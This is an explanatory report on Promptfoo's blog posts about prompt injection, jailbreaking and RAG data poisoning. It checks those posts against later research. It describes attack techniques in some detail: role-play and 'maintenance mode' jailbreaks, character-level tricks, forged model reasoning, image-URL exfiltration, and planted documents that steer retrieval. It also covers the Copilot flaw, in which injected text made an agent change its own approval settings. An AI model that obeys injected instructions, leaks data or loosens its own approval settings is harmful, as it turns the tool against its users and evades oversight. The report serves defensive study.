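# Promptfoo's blog and guides on prompt injection, jailbreaking and RAG security

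## Promptfoo, its blog and the basic concepts

Promptfoo is an open-source program for testing software built on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A San Francisco company of the same name develops it. According to Promptfoo's description on the code-hosting site GitHub, developers use the program for evaluation, which means checking whether an application answers well, and for red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

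The company has run a blog since July 2024. Many of its posts teach developers how attackers manipulate language-model applications, and many also promote the program. In March 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy the company.

### Where attacks enter an application

A company might give its staff an assistant that answers questions about internal rules. An employee asks how many days of leave she can carry into next year. The language model behind the assistant has never seen the company's handbook, so the software around the model searches a collection of internal documents, picks the few passages that look closest to the question, and gives them to the model along with the question. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The software also puts a system prompt at the start of the model's input. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which in this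 case are to answer only from the passages provided, keep answers short, and never discuss an individual's salary.

The model therefore gets text from three sources. The developer wrote the system prompt, and the employee wrote the question. The passages could come from anyone whose files end up in the collection, including a supplier whose brochure somebody saved to the shared drive. Labels in the input identify each piece, and model makers train their models to give the developer's instructions more weight. But the model still processes the whole input as one sequence of text, and its design doesn't guarantee that it will treat a passage only as information. If the brochure contains an instruction, the model may follow it.

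Prompt injection exploits this weakness by getting an application's model to follow untrusted text as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the text is in the user's input. An employee might type something designed to make the assistant drop its rule about salaries. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instruction in content that the model reads, such as the brochure. The victim is then the employee who asks about leave, and she may not notice anything odd.

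RAG poisoning means planting documents in the collection to change the assistant's answers. For the attack to work, the search has to retrieve the planted file for the question, and the model has to rely on it. The file doesn't need to contain any instructions. A forged handbook page stating that all unused leave lapses in December would be enough to mislead the employee. If the page also contains a hidden instruction to the model, the attack is both RAG poisoning and indirect prompt injection.

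Jailbreaking has a different target. Model makers train their models to refuse certain requests, for instance for help with building a weapon, and a user who gets the model to comply anyway, perhaps by presenting the request as part of a story, has jailbroken it. The company's documents need play no part in this, and the same trick might work on the bare model with no assistant around it. (Security writers disagree about where jailbreaking ends and prompt injection begins.)

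So far the assistant can only produce text. If the company also lets it open files and send email, it becomes an agent, a model that can take actions through tools. The hidden order in the brochure is then more dangerous, because it could be an order to collect salary records and email them to an outside address. Moving private data out of a system to an attacker is called exfiltration.

Promptfoo divides the testing of such an assistant among plugins, strategies and graders. A plugin generates test inputs for one kind of failure, such as disclosing salaries. A strategy changes how those inputs reach the assistant, for example by encoding them or by spreading a request over several messages. A grader, which is either another model or a fixed rule, checks the reply to see whether the attack succeeded. The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks, or of attack goals,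 that the grader counts as successful. These two shares can differ widely. If a test makes five attempts at each of 20 goals and the grader counts 12 of the 100 attempts as successes, the rate per attempt is 12%. If those 12 successes fall on eight different goals, the rate per goal is 40%.

### From side project to OpenAI

Ian Webster began writing Promptfoo on nights and weekends while he led the language-model engineering team at the chat platform Discord. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, Webster had found that conventional security scanners could not handle prompt injection or unauthorized promises in a model's replies to users. In 2024 he turned the project into a company with Michael D'Angelo, former vice president of engineering and head of AI at the identity-verification firm Smile Identity.

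In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo recall that they originally wanted to make it easy to test AI applications systematically. They then realised that adversarial tests most often held up releases, especially in large companies. Companies that develop AI models also used the program. Promptfoo's *Press Center* links to a 2024 OpenAI training session that features it and to a nine-lesson course on prompt evaluation from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

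Promptfoo raised about $23.4 million over two rounds. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz provided $5 million in seed funding in 2024, and Insight Partners led an $18.4 million round in July 2025. Kovacs's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* cites PitchBook data showing a valuation of $86 million after the second round.

The company's user figures also rose quickly, though they do not all measure the same thing. The Next Web reports that at the time of the July 2025 round, Promptfoo claimed more than 125,000 developers and over 30 Fortune 500 companies running its enterprise platform in production. Eight months later, Webster and D'Angelo wrote that more than 350,000 developers had ever used the program, that 130,000 were active each month, and that teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 (more than 125 companies) relied on it. Some of those teams may use only the free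 program, so the two company figures do not show that enterprise customers quadrupled.

OpenAI and Promptfoo announced their acquisition agreement on 9 March 2026 without disclosing the price. OpenAI (2026) planned to make automated red teaming a native part of Frontier, its platform where businesses create and run agents, by building in Promptfoo's technology. Both companies promised to keep developing the open-source program, and Promptfoo's founders said it would still support models from a range of providers. The founders' promise matters because customers use Promptfoo to test models that compete with OpenAI's.

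In both announcements, the purchase was subject to customary closing conditions. It probably closed within about a week. A copy of the project's front page on the code-hosting site CNB contains a notice from Promptfoo, dated 16 March 2026, that the company "has joined OpenAI". By the end of March, a banner with the same wording appeared across the company's website, including its merchandise store, *The Prompt Shop*. By mid-April, Promptfoo described itself on GitHub as "now part of OpenAI".

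Neither company appears to have issued a formal notice of closing. The wording is also weaker evidence than it looks, because The Next Web's headline described Promptfoo as "now part of OpenAI" when the deal was only an agreement. As of August, OpenAI's announcement still described the closing as a future event, but companies rarely edit old press releases. The deal had probably closed by 16 March, though the exact day is unknown.

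OpenAI's later actions fit that reading. On 3 June, OpenAI (2026) told developers that it was winding down Evals, its hosted product for evaluating models, and recommended Promptfoo instead. Developers who switch have to rebuild their tests by hand, and OpenAI advises them to validate any rebuilt grader before relying on it, especially if the grader is a language model. Evals is scheduled to shut down on 30 November, according to *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026).

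Promptfoo has so far remained open source, as promised. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), a comparison of 16 products, reported that it was still under the permissive MIT licence on 9 November. The comparison also listed a release from 25 October and about 27,000 stars, which GitHub users use to bookmark projects they like. The free edition allows up to 10,000 probes, or test attacks, a month.

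### The blog

On 4 August 2026, Promptfoo's online blog archive held 69 posts, dated from 1 July 2024 to 12 March 2026. Nineteen appeared in 2024, 45 in 2025 and five in 2026. The pace was uneven, with ten posts in July 2025, the month of the second funding round, and none in January 2026.

Promptfoo labels each post by subject, so the labels give little idea of what kind of evidence a post contains. "Security Vulnerability", for instance, covers a conceptual article on prompt injection and jailbreaking, a guide to testing agents with Promptfoo, and an analysis of a reported security failure at the consulting firm McKinsey. Sorting the posts roughly by title and summary is more useful here.

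| Genre | Posts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Explainers and commentary | 31 | *Prompt Injection: A Comprehensive Guide*; *RAG Data Poisoning: Key Concepts Explained* |
| How-to guides | 15 | *How to Red Team Claude*; *How to Red Team GPT* |
| Company and product news | 14 | *Promptfoo Raises $5M to Fix Vulnerabilities in AI Applications*; *Promptfoo for Enterprise* |
| Promptfoo's own tests | 5 | *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*; *OpenClaw at Work* |
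| Tool comparisons | 4 | *Promptfoo vs Garak*; *Promptfoo vs PyRIT* |

Some posts fit more than one category. *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety*, from December 2025, could count as an explainer or as a test, and several how-to guides are also product announcements. The proportions are still roughly clear. Explainers make up nearly half the blog, and they are only as reliable as the outside research and incident reports they summarise. Few posts mainly report the company's own experiments.

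Two of those five experiments have little to do with security. One measured political bias in language models, and the other catalogued questions that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek would not answer freely. The second study is the only research whose news coverage the company highlights on its press page. The other three experiments are a red-team exercise on DeepSeek-R1, a first-day assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and a laboratory attack on the AI agent OpenClaw through a malicious web page. Three of the four comparisons compare a Promptfoo product with a rival, such as NVIDIA's scanner garak or Microsoft's red-teaming framework PyRIT.

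The central explainers are also among the older posts. The guide to prompt injection dates from 9 October 2024, the article on securing RAG applications from 14 October, the one on RAG poisoning from 4 November, and the guide to jailbreaking from 7 January 2025. Their explanations of how attacks work may well still be accurate, but any descriptions of how a particular model behaves concern models that are now two years old.

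Company staff wrote nearly all the posts. Promptfoo's *Authors* lists 22 by Webster, 15 by principal solutions architect Vanessa Sauter, five each by D'Angelo and developer advocate Tabs Fakier, and a combined five by two colleagues. These add up to 52, so the tally predates the full archive. D'Angelo later overtook Webster, and wrote nine of the 18 recent posts on the blog's front page in July 2026, while Webster wrote three.

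The blog is separate from the product documentation, although they share a website and cover some of the same subjects. RAG poisoning, for example, has an explainer on the blog and a page in the documentation for the plugin that tests for it. A blog post has a date, and usually an author and an argument. A documentation page explains how to use the program, and the company revises it as the program changes. Promptfoo's site map from May 2026 includes 68 documentation pages on individual plugins or families of plugins and 31 on strategies, as well as a set of guides. The documentation also includes Promptfoo's *Release Notes*, which record new features month by month. A third resource, the Language Model Security DB, lists published attacks on language models and has its own entry in the site's menu.

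The last post in the archive, the OpenClaw test, appeared three days after the OpenAI announcement. No new post had followed by 4 August, nearly five months later. The longest earlier gap was 52 days. The order of events does not establish that the purchase caused the gap. Promptfoo has since extended the documentation to OpenAI's GPT-6 models, so work on the product clearly continued.

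## Explainers on prompt injection and jailbreaking

Most of the blog's teaching on prompt injection and jailbreaking is in three posts: Ian Webster's guides to prompt injection (October 2024) and jailbreaking (January 2025), and Michael D'Angelo's comparison of the two (18 August 2025). The posts rely on invented examples, other people's research and disclosed software flaws, and report no original experiments, so the best way to check them is against what researchers have measured since.

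### Instructions and data in one stream

Webster, in *Prompt Injection*, argues that a model can't distinguish an attacker's instruction from a genuine one because it processes its whole input as one sequence of tokens (words and word fragments). D'Angelo gives the same account in Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking* and compares the attack to SQL injection, in which a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database runs part of that text as code. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending the command and the data separately, but language models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from data.

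One of Webster's examples shows how an injected instruction can leak data even if the model has no tool for sending messages. A user asks an assistant about sea serpents, and the assistant loads a web page that an attacker controls. The page contains an instruction to include an image in the reply, whose address points to the attacker's server and contains the chat history. Displaying the reply on the user's screen triggers a request to that address, which sends the history to the attacker.

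Later research supports Webster's conclusion but complicates his explanation. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much the labels on each piece of the input affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the labels for five roles, including the user, tools and the model's own reasoning, then trained a simple classifier to predict the label from that activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label.

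Next, they ran the classifier on a conversation about gardening with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, and found that the style of the text affected the results more than its label did. For the model's reasoning passages, the classifier gave an average probability of 85% that the text was reasoning. With the labels removed, the figure was 83%. When the researchers labelled the whole conversation as user input, it was 85% again, and the probability for "user" was only 2%.

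Webster's claim that models can't tell instructions apart is therefore slightly too simple. Labels have a measurable effect inside the model, but an attacker can override them by imitating the right style. The effect of style also helps explain why the wording of an attack matters so much, which the single stream of tokens can't explain by itself.

### Four families of jailbreak

In *Jailbreaking LLMs*, Webster treats jailbreaking as a form of social engineering, the kind of manipulation con artists use on people. He describes 39 techniques in four families and briefly explains why each should work.

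The 12 prompt engineering attacks depend on how the user words or lays out a request. A user might claim that the model is in a maintenance mode with its restrictions switched off, or complain that a truly helpful system would answer without warnings. A user might also show the model a harmless question with a detailed answer, then ask for a harmful answer in the same format. Webster says these attacks work because model makers train models to follow instructions and be helpful, and because models tend to continue a pattern.

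Context manipulation, which includes nine techniques, places a request in a setting that makes it look legitimate. The user may ask for a scene in a story, an account of a historical crime or a demonstration for a security test, or may claim to be an expert with clearance. These attacks exploit the allowances that models make for fiction, scholarship and security work. A model that refused every mention of crime would be of little use to novelists and historians, so its developers have to allow some of these requests.

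Technical exploits change a prompt's characters rather than its argument. The guide lists 12, including putting an invisible character in the middle of a word, replacing a Latin letter with an identical-looking Cyrillic one, and encoding the whole request. They work when a filter that looks for the literal word misses the altered version but the model can still read it. Webster notes that some of these are not strictly jailbreaks, because they depend on how software interprets or displays text.

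The last six techniques are conversational. The user starts with a general question and uses each answer to justify a narrower one, or establishes a false identity over several messages before asking for anything harmful. Each message looks reasonable by itself, and Webster thinks models tend to stay consistent with what they have already said. Programs can also run these attacks. In Meta's GOAT, an attacking model generates each message in response to the target's last reply.

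The families are more useful as a checklist than as a classification. Academic framing appears in the first two families, and prompt engineering includes a method that takes several questions. One technique, which hides a fake system instruction in a passage for translation, is really prompt injection. Webster gives no success rates, so a developer can't tell which of the 39 techniques still work, or on which models.

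His reasons are plausible but untested, and an experiment by Ye and colleagues shows why that matters. They used a model to write fake reasoning in the style of a target model's own, and added it to harmful requests from a set of 313. Six OpenAI models had complied with at most 4% of plain requests and standard jailbreaks. With the fake reasoning, success rates exceeded 80% on three of the models and ranged from 17% to 52% on the other three, all from the GPT-5 family.

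Absurd justifications, such as permission that depends on the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded about as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%), though by Webster's account a good cover story should help. Rewriting the same arguments in a different style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%, so for this attack, sounding like the model's own reasoning mattered far more than being persuasive.

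Social engineering may still describe many other attacks well. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering. If so, the examples in all three Promptfoo posts look dated, since many of them just tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions.

### Where jailbreaking ends

Webster and D'Angelo classify one of the best-known attacks differently. In "Do Anything Now", or DAN, a user asks a chatbot to play a character that has no rules. Webster's 2024 guide presents DAN as an example of direct prompt injection, while D'Angelo's 2025 comparison lists it as a jailbreak. Users tricked Discord's chatbot Clyde by asking it to speak as a dead grandmother who had worked in a napalm factory. The 2024 guide calls this prompt injection too, but it would be a jailbreak under the 2025 definitions.

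D'Angelo takes his distinction from Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". In a post dated 5 March, Willison (2024) defines prompt injection as attacking an application by joining untrusted input to the developer's trusted prompt, and jailbreaking as subverting the safety measures in the model itself. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes Willison's test: "if there's no concatenation of trusted and untrusted strings, it's not prompt injection".

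D'Angelo says that Willison was the first to make this distinction, which is roughly right. Schulhoff (2024) had published a similar one a month earlier in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, after giving up the view that jailbreaking is a type of prompt injection. But a discussion on X had changed his mind, and in Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024) he credits Willison with clarifying the difference there.

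OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, takes the view that Schulhoff abandoned. Its 2025 list for language-model applications classifies jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. The security company Pillar Security says MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, does the same.

The case for Willison's definition is mostly practical. A jailbreak usually gives users text they asked for, and the model's maker can reduce the risk through safety training. Prompt injection can turn an application against a user who did nothing wrong, and the application's developer has to limit the damage. Pillar Security adds that some vendors promise "prompt injection protection" without saying which attacks they mean, so a buyer may get a jailbreak filter that doesn't stop poisoned documents.

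OWASP's grouping is simpler and reflects that both attacks manipulate a model through crafted input. Ye and colleagues strengthen the case for it by showing that forged reasoning worked both as a jailbreak and as an instruction hidden in a web page. They count a jailbreak as prompt injection only if it imitates a more trusted role. Even Willison (2026) tagged his summary of their paper with both terms.

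Willison's test is also hard to apply because nearly every commercial chatbot has a system prompt, so even a DAN message is joined to trusted text. In practice, the two attacks differ in whether the message defeats the developer's rules or the model's safety training, and a single message could do both.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by classifying attacks according to whose wishes they defeat. It defines a jailbreak as a user working against the model's designer, and prompt injection as an outsider working against the user. OpenAI also describes prompt injection as the work of a third party. This definition makes the victim clear but mostly excludes direct injection. OWASP's broad category is the safer choice for planning tests, provided the developer tests for both attacks separately.

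### Two flaws in coding tools

In Promptfoo's comparison, D'Angelo blames several breaches in 2025 on organisations that confused prompt injection with jailbreaking and defended against both in the same way. His evidence is two flaws in programming tools, each with a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a disclosed software vulnerability.

CVE-2025-54132 affected the code editor Cursor, which could draw diagrams from text in its chat window. An attacker could get the model to include a remote image in a diagram. Cursor could then send private data to the attacker's server when it fetched the image, much as in Webster's sea serpent example. The flaw had a severity score of 4.4 out of 10, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3.

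CVE-2025-53773 was more serious, with a score of 7.8. It affected GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, in Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code. An injected instruction could make the assistant change the editor's settings so that it could act without the user's approval. The assistant could then run the attacker's commands on the user's computer. Microsoft released a fix in August 2025.

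These cases show that prompt injection can lead to data theft and to control of a computer. Neither shows that anyone confused it with jailbreaking, and neither involves a jailbreak, although D'Angelo introduces them as evidence that both attacks have compromised production systems. They are also weak support for a claim about breaches, because a CVE number records a flaw without establishing that criminals used it.

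The comparison also contradicts itself about jailbreaking. D'Angelo writes that it "stays within the model's text generation", and a table in the post lists tools, files and databases as out of its reach. Elsewhere in the post, he warns that jailbreaking an agent with system privileges can lead to a real compromise. The warning is correct, because an agent's output includes requests to its tools, and a user who overcomes its safety training may get harmful actions as well as harmful text. Three months later, Promptfoo published a post in which Webster jailbreaks the programming agent Claude Code into carrying out malicious operations. The damage from both jailbreaking and prompt injection depends on what the application lets the model do.

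### From filters to fixed limits

Webster's 2024 guide recommends testing before release, filters and detectors during use, and a design that limits damage. The design advice includes giving the model only the access it needs, isolating it from other systems and requiring human approval for critical actions. Webster also tells developers to keep system instructions and user input in separate memory spaces, which is impossible for a single model that reads everything as one stream. The closest practical equivalent uses two models. In CaMeL, a design Red Hat describes, one model plans the actions, another handles untrusted data, and fixed security policies govern what the data can affect.

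The jailbreaking guide has six layers of defence:

1. Cleaning up the input
2. Monitoring the conversation
3. Looking for unusual behaviour across users
4. Filtering responses
5. Testing regularly
6. Preparing for incidents

Limits on the model's access are missing, which may be reasonable for a chatbot that only writes text, but not for an agent. Webster also concedes that monitoring whole conversations is extremely difficult and usually needs human moderators or another model.

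By August 2025, D'Angelo's advice centred on fixed limits. He recommends that applications contact only approved network addresses, remove remote images from replies, and require explicit authorisation before any privileged operation. Ordinary code enforces these rules, so they hold even when an attack on the model succeeds. The first two rules would have addressed the Cursor flaw. For Copilot, the important limit is one that stops an agent from changing its own approval settings, and D'Angelo includes a test for that.

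The first guide already included limited access, so the main change was in emphasis. Others had given similar advice earlier. Willison reported in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had tested the model in 2024 and concluded that system instructions were "still not a security boundary".

The strongest evidence for the change comes from Nasr and colleagues, a group of 14 that includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had stopped nearly all attacks in their original evaluations. Those evaluations had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or generic attack programs. When the group adapted each attack to the defence and gave it plenty of computing power, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

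One of these defences repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model following that request. Another marks the trusted text with special symbols. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but an automated search that learned from its failures succeeded more than 95% of the time. In a competition with over 500 participants, people found 178 successful attacks on the first defence and 265 on the second.

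The researchers tested each defence separately, so they did not show that Webster's layers would fail together. Several filters might stop an attack that gets past one. But a determined attacker can adapt to a set of filters, whereas better wording doesn't weaken a rule that blocks unknown network addresses. Fixed limits still leave gaps, because an assistant that has to send email can send the wrong email, and no network rule will stop it from giving a false answer.

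Training has improved since then. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained against a group of defending models. The attacker was rewarded for successful attacks, and the defenders for resisting them. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Fake reasoning similar to Ye and colleagues' forgeries had succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but now succeeded less than 10% of the time.

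This large improvement makes the 2025 comparison look too pessimistic about model defences. But the 0.05% figure measures resistance to an attacker whose methods the model had already been exposed to in training. It is also a rate per attempt, so if attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Ye and colleagues distinguish between recognising where text comes from and memorising what attacks look like, and OpenAI's results don't show which GPT-5.6 has learned to do. OpenAI still uses layered safeguards and real-time monitoring.

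Webster claimed in 2024 that automated red teaming tends to be more effective than manual testing. A year later, Nasr and colleagues still considered human attackers the most effective. In OpenAI's test against GPT-5.1, however, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human attackers in 13%. This result supports Webster's claim for one exceptionally well-resourced system, which OpenAI keeps for internal use, but it is little evidence about the tools available to Promptfoo's users in 2024.

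### Dates and citations

At least one sentence in the 2024 guide must have been written later. In a list of research directions, Webster mentions designs that separate processing instructions from generating content, and gives gpt-5-mini as OpenAI's most recent attempt. According to the software company Box, OpenAI released that model on 7 August 2025, ten months after the guide appeared.

The original sentence probably named gpt-4o-mini. Willison noted in *Prompt injection sample against gpt-4o-mini* that it was OpenAI's first model to use the "instruction hierarchy", which is training to give the developer's instructions more weight. That fits the subject of the sentence, although it is not a new architecture.

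Promptfoo's staff have replaced model names in bulk before. In a copy of the company's code on DagsHub, a single change updated gpt-4o-mini to gpt-4.1-mini across dozens of examples. Staff edit blog posts in the same code repository, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of promptfoo*. A later bulk replacement may have accidentally changed a model name in the guide, though only an earlier copy of the post could confirm this.

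The jailbreaking guide has also changed since publication. It recommends running Promptfoo on Node.js version 24, which did not exist in January 2025. The date on a post shows when it first appeared, but parts of the text may be much newer.

Two of the jailbreaking guide's citations are also doubtful. Webster cites a Berkeley paper called "Token-Level Attacks Against Language Models" for the claim that character-level tricks bypass safety measures, and a Google paper called "Combining Adversarial Attacks for More Effective Jailbreaks" for the claim that attacks over several messages can work much better than single prompts. The guide gives no authors or years for either paper. The Berkeley paper may not exist under that title, since a web search found no match, but that is far from proof. The Google title is also unconfirmed. Developers should find the papers before citing them for either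 claim.

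## Explainers on RAG poisoning and data leakage

Promptfoo published three posts that deal with RAG security between October 2024 and March 2025. Sauter's *How Do You Secure RAG Applications?* concentrates on which users may see which documents. Webster's *RAG Data Poisoning* covers documents that an attacker has planted. Promptfoo's *Sensitive Information Disclosure in LLMs* is mostly about data that models memorise in training, with a short passage on leaks through retrieval. None of the three reports an experiment. Webster quotes a statistic from other people's research but leaves out a condition that changes its meaning.

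### How a planted document reaches the answer

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) identify two requirements for poisoning. The search must select the planted document (the retrieval condition), and the model must act on it (the generation condition). Meeting only one achieves little. When they planted texts that merely repeated the question, the search found them every time, but the attack succeeded for only 3% of questions on one dataset.

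Retrieval usually depends on a similarity score. A program called an embedding model turns the question and each document into a long list of numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists. The score measures how close two lists are. On one common scale, cosine similarity, the maximum is 1. The system ranks the documents by score and gives the top few to the language model.

In Webster's example, an attacker writes a fake security update notice and fills it with words people use when they ask about verifying an account. When a user asks how to do this, the notice gets a similarity score of 0.89, so the system retrieves it. The model then repeats the notice's false procedure, which tells the user to email their login details to the attacker.

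The notice's rank matters more than its score of 0.89. If the system retrieves five documents and five genuine help pages score 0.92, the model never sees the notice. Even if the model does see it, a genuine page retrieved alongside it might lead the model to the right answer.

Webster also lists five types of attack and labels only the first as indirect prompt injection. He applies the label too narrowly, since his examples of all five contain an instruction to the model.

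| Type | What the planted document does | Indirect prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction injection | Orders the model to drop a safeguard | Yes |
| Context poisoning | Tells the model to disregard other documents, for instance by calling their contact details outdated | Yes |
| Retrieval manipulation | Repeats keywords and urgent headings so that the search selects it | Only if it also contains an instruction |
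| Data extraction | Asks the model to gather passwords or keys from other documents | Yes |
| Prompt leakage | Asks the model to reveal its system prompt | Yes |

The list has no entry for a document that simply states something false. Webster's main example, on account verification, fits none of his types because he attributes its result to "false knowledge". His statistic also comes from research on false statements.

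### Where the 90% figure comes from

Webster writes that "just five carefully crafted documents in a database of millions" can manipulate responses 90% of the time. The figures match PoisonedRAG, but Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each question they targeted, so an attacker would need 500 texts to change the answers to 100 questions.

The researchers used three public collections of between 2.7 million and 8.8 million texts, and chose 100 factual questions for each. GPT-4 generated a wrong answer to each question and short passages supporting it. In the version of the attack without access to the search system, each planted text was the question followed by one of these passages. The system retrieved five texts per question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the attack succeeded for 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three collections, and the results for GPT-4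 were similar.

This is less surprising than the size of the database suggests, because the system retrieved five texts and the researchers had planted five, so the model was usually given only planted texts. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, 96% of the retrieved texts were planted. When only one of the five retrieved texts was planted, the success rate fell to between 44% and 54%.

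The planted texts do not corrupt the system as a whole. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions they had not targeted, the search retrieved a planted text for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed.

An attacker therefore has to guess what people will ask. Promptfoo's *RAG Arbitrary Query Poisoning*, an entry in the company's database of published attacks, describes this as a limitation of earlier poisoning methods. The newer attack in that entry avoids it by adding text to the user's question, but the attacker must control something between the user and the assistant, such as a compromised app. The limitation is fairly mild, because the attacker only needs to know that employees will ask about leave, not how they will word the question. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the targeted questions, the earlier attack still succeeded 79% to 93% of the time.

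### Later measurements

In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack with GPT-4o-mini, and it succeeded 62% of the time on Natural Questions. The rate fell to 11% when they added more documents containing the correct answers, and to 3% when they added still more. The number of genuine documents on the same point seems to matter far more than the total size of the collection. This is a problem for a company handbook, which may have only one page about leave.

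Planted instructions also did much better in this benchmark than in the original study, where Zou and colleagues found them less effective than false statements on Natural Questions (62% against 97%). With GPT-4o-mini, instructions succeeded 94% of the time, more often than false statements. The 90% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for Webster's five types, and could be too high or too low.

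Attackers may need fewer than five documents per question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced an attack designed to work with one. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared one planted passage with five, using the PoisonedRAG method and Meta's small model Llama 3 8B. On Natural Questions, one passage per question produced 64 apparent successes in 100, and five produced 92. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one source, the counts were 60 and 96.

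These counts are too high because they include any answer that mentions the attacker's claim, even to reject it. On HotpotQA, 17 answers contained the claim before anyone planted a passage. When Dahal and Xiong had another model judge whether each answer endorsed the claim, the counts for one passage fell to 42 on Natural Questions and 35 on HotpotQA, so one document is often enough, but well short of 90% of the time.

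An attack's success also depends on the model. *DenialRAG* (2026) compared single-document attacks on eight models from four vendors and found that no attack worked best against all of them. Zhang and colleagues found Claude markedly more resistant than the other models they tested. But stronger models are still vulnerable. *ADMIT* (2025) attacked retrieval-based fact-checking systems and succeeded 67% of the time against reasoning models and 65% against commercial systems, even when the retrieved material included evidence against the false claim.

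Laboratory set-ups may exaggerate the risk from long documents. Working systems usually split these into chunks before storing them, which can separate the words that match a question from the false answer. *Confundo* (2026) reports that earlier attacks worked only when documents were not split, and proposes one meant to survive splitting. An attacker could also write a document short enough to fit in one chunk.

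### Leakage without poisoning

An assistant can reveal confidential documents even if nobody has planted anything in its document collection. If the collection includes the company's salary file and the search ignores permissions, an employee who asks what a colleague earns may get the answer. A rule in the system prompt against discussing salaries would not reliably prevent this.

Sauter gives the best advice in the three posts, which is to assume that a user can extract anything in the collection. She recommends leaving sensitive data out where possible. Where it has to be included, the database should enforce permissions, and the software should search with the user's credentials instead of an account that can read everything. The model then never receives a document that the user isn't allowed to see, so keeping it private doesn't depend on the model refusing to reveal it.

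The 2025 post on sensitive information helps distinguish leaks through retrieval from memorisation. If a model memorised private data in training, the developer has to rely on measures such as better training or output filters. A leak through retrieval comes from badly configured access, which the developer can fix without changing the model.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, surveyed 118 papers on RAG defences, and their findings support Sauter. In one test, a system that fetched documents first and checked permissions afterwards still exposed unauthorised material in 86.1% of queries. Sauter recommends filtering both before and after the search, and this result suggests that the filter before the search is the essential one. In other tests, enforcing permissions inside the database eliminated leakage between customers, though in one of them only 0.2% of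 1,000 queries had leaked data to begin with.

Such controls depend on accurate labels. Some defences in the survey remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the documents' labels were wrong. Inferring permissions with AI is even riskier. One AI filter that judged access by the user's role did slightly worse than a simple fixed filter.

Output filters are a weak substitute. Sauter warns that relying on them to catch personal data creates a single point of failure. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that reduced a model's word-for-word copying of long passages to zero, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts.

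### Copilot and Slack AI

Webster's real-world examples combine planted content with data theft. Johann Rehberger found a chain of weaknesses in Microsoft 365 Copilot that started with a malicious email or document. An injected instruction made Copilot use its tools to fetch sensitive data automatically. The attack then hid the data in invisible characters, a technique called ASCII smuggling, and displayed a link to the attacker's site. Webster says this gave access to emails and documents.

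Researchers exploited the Slack AI flaw disclosed in August 2024 by planting content in a public channel for the assistant to retrieve. The assistant also retrieved private data from elsewhere in Slack, and that data leaked through a clickable link.

Both cases show that such attacks were possible in widely used products, but not that they are common, since researchers found the flaws and Webster reports no victims. He also lists two attacks on ChatGPT. One planted instructions in its long-term memory, which made it keep sending out data across chats. The other used content from an untrusted website, so it was indirect prompt injection but did not poison a stored collection.

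Permission checks at retrieval may not stop this kind of attack. If the person using the assistant is allowed to read the private data, the check will pass, and the planted instruction runs with that person's access. Stopping the theft then depends on preventing the data from being sent out, for example with the limits on links and network addresses that D'Angelo later recommended. Permission checks also don't stop a forged handbook page, because every employee may be allowed to read it.

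### Testing the defences

Besides access control, Webster recommends scanning incoming documents, checking their embeddings (the lists of numbers used in the search), looking for instructions in retrieved text, and filtering responses. He tells developers to flag documents whose embeddings are unusually large or far from those of legitimate content, which contradicts his earlier statement that statistical anomaly detection is insufficient against sophisticated poisoning.

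His earlier warning is the better guide. An attacker wants the planted document to resemble an ordinary question, so there is no reason to expect an outlier. A PoisonedRAG text begins with the question itself. Zhang and colleagues tested a detector called Norm, the mathematical term for a vector's size, and it reduced the attack's success rate only from 62% to 61%. A filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, did little better, probably because a language model had written the false passages in fluent English.

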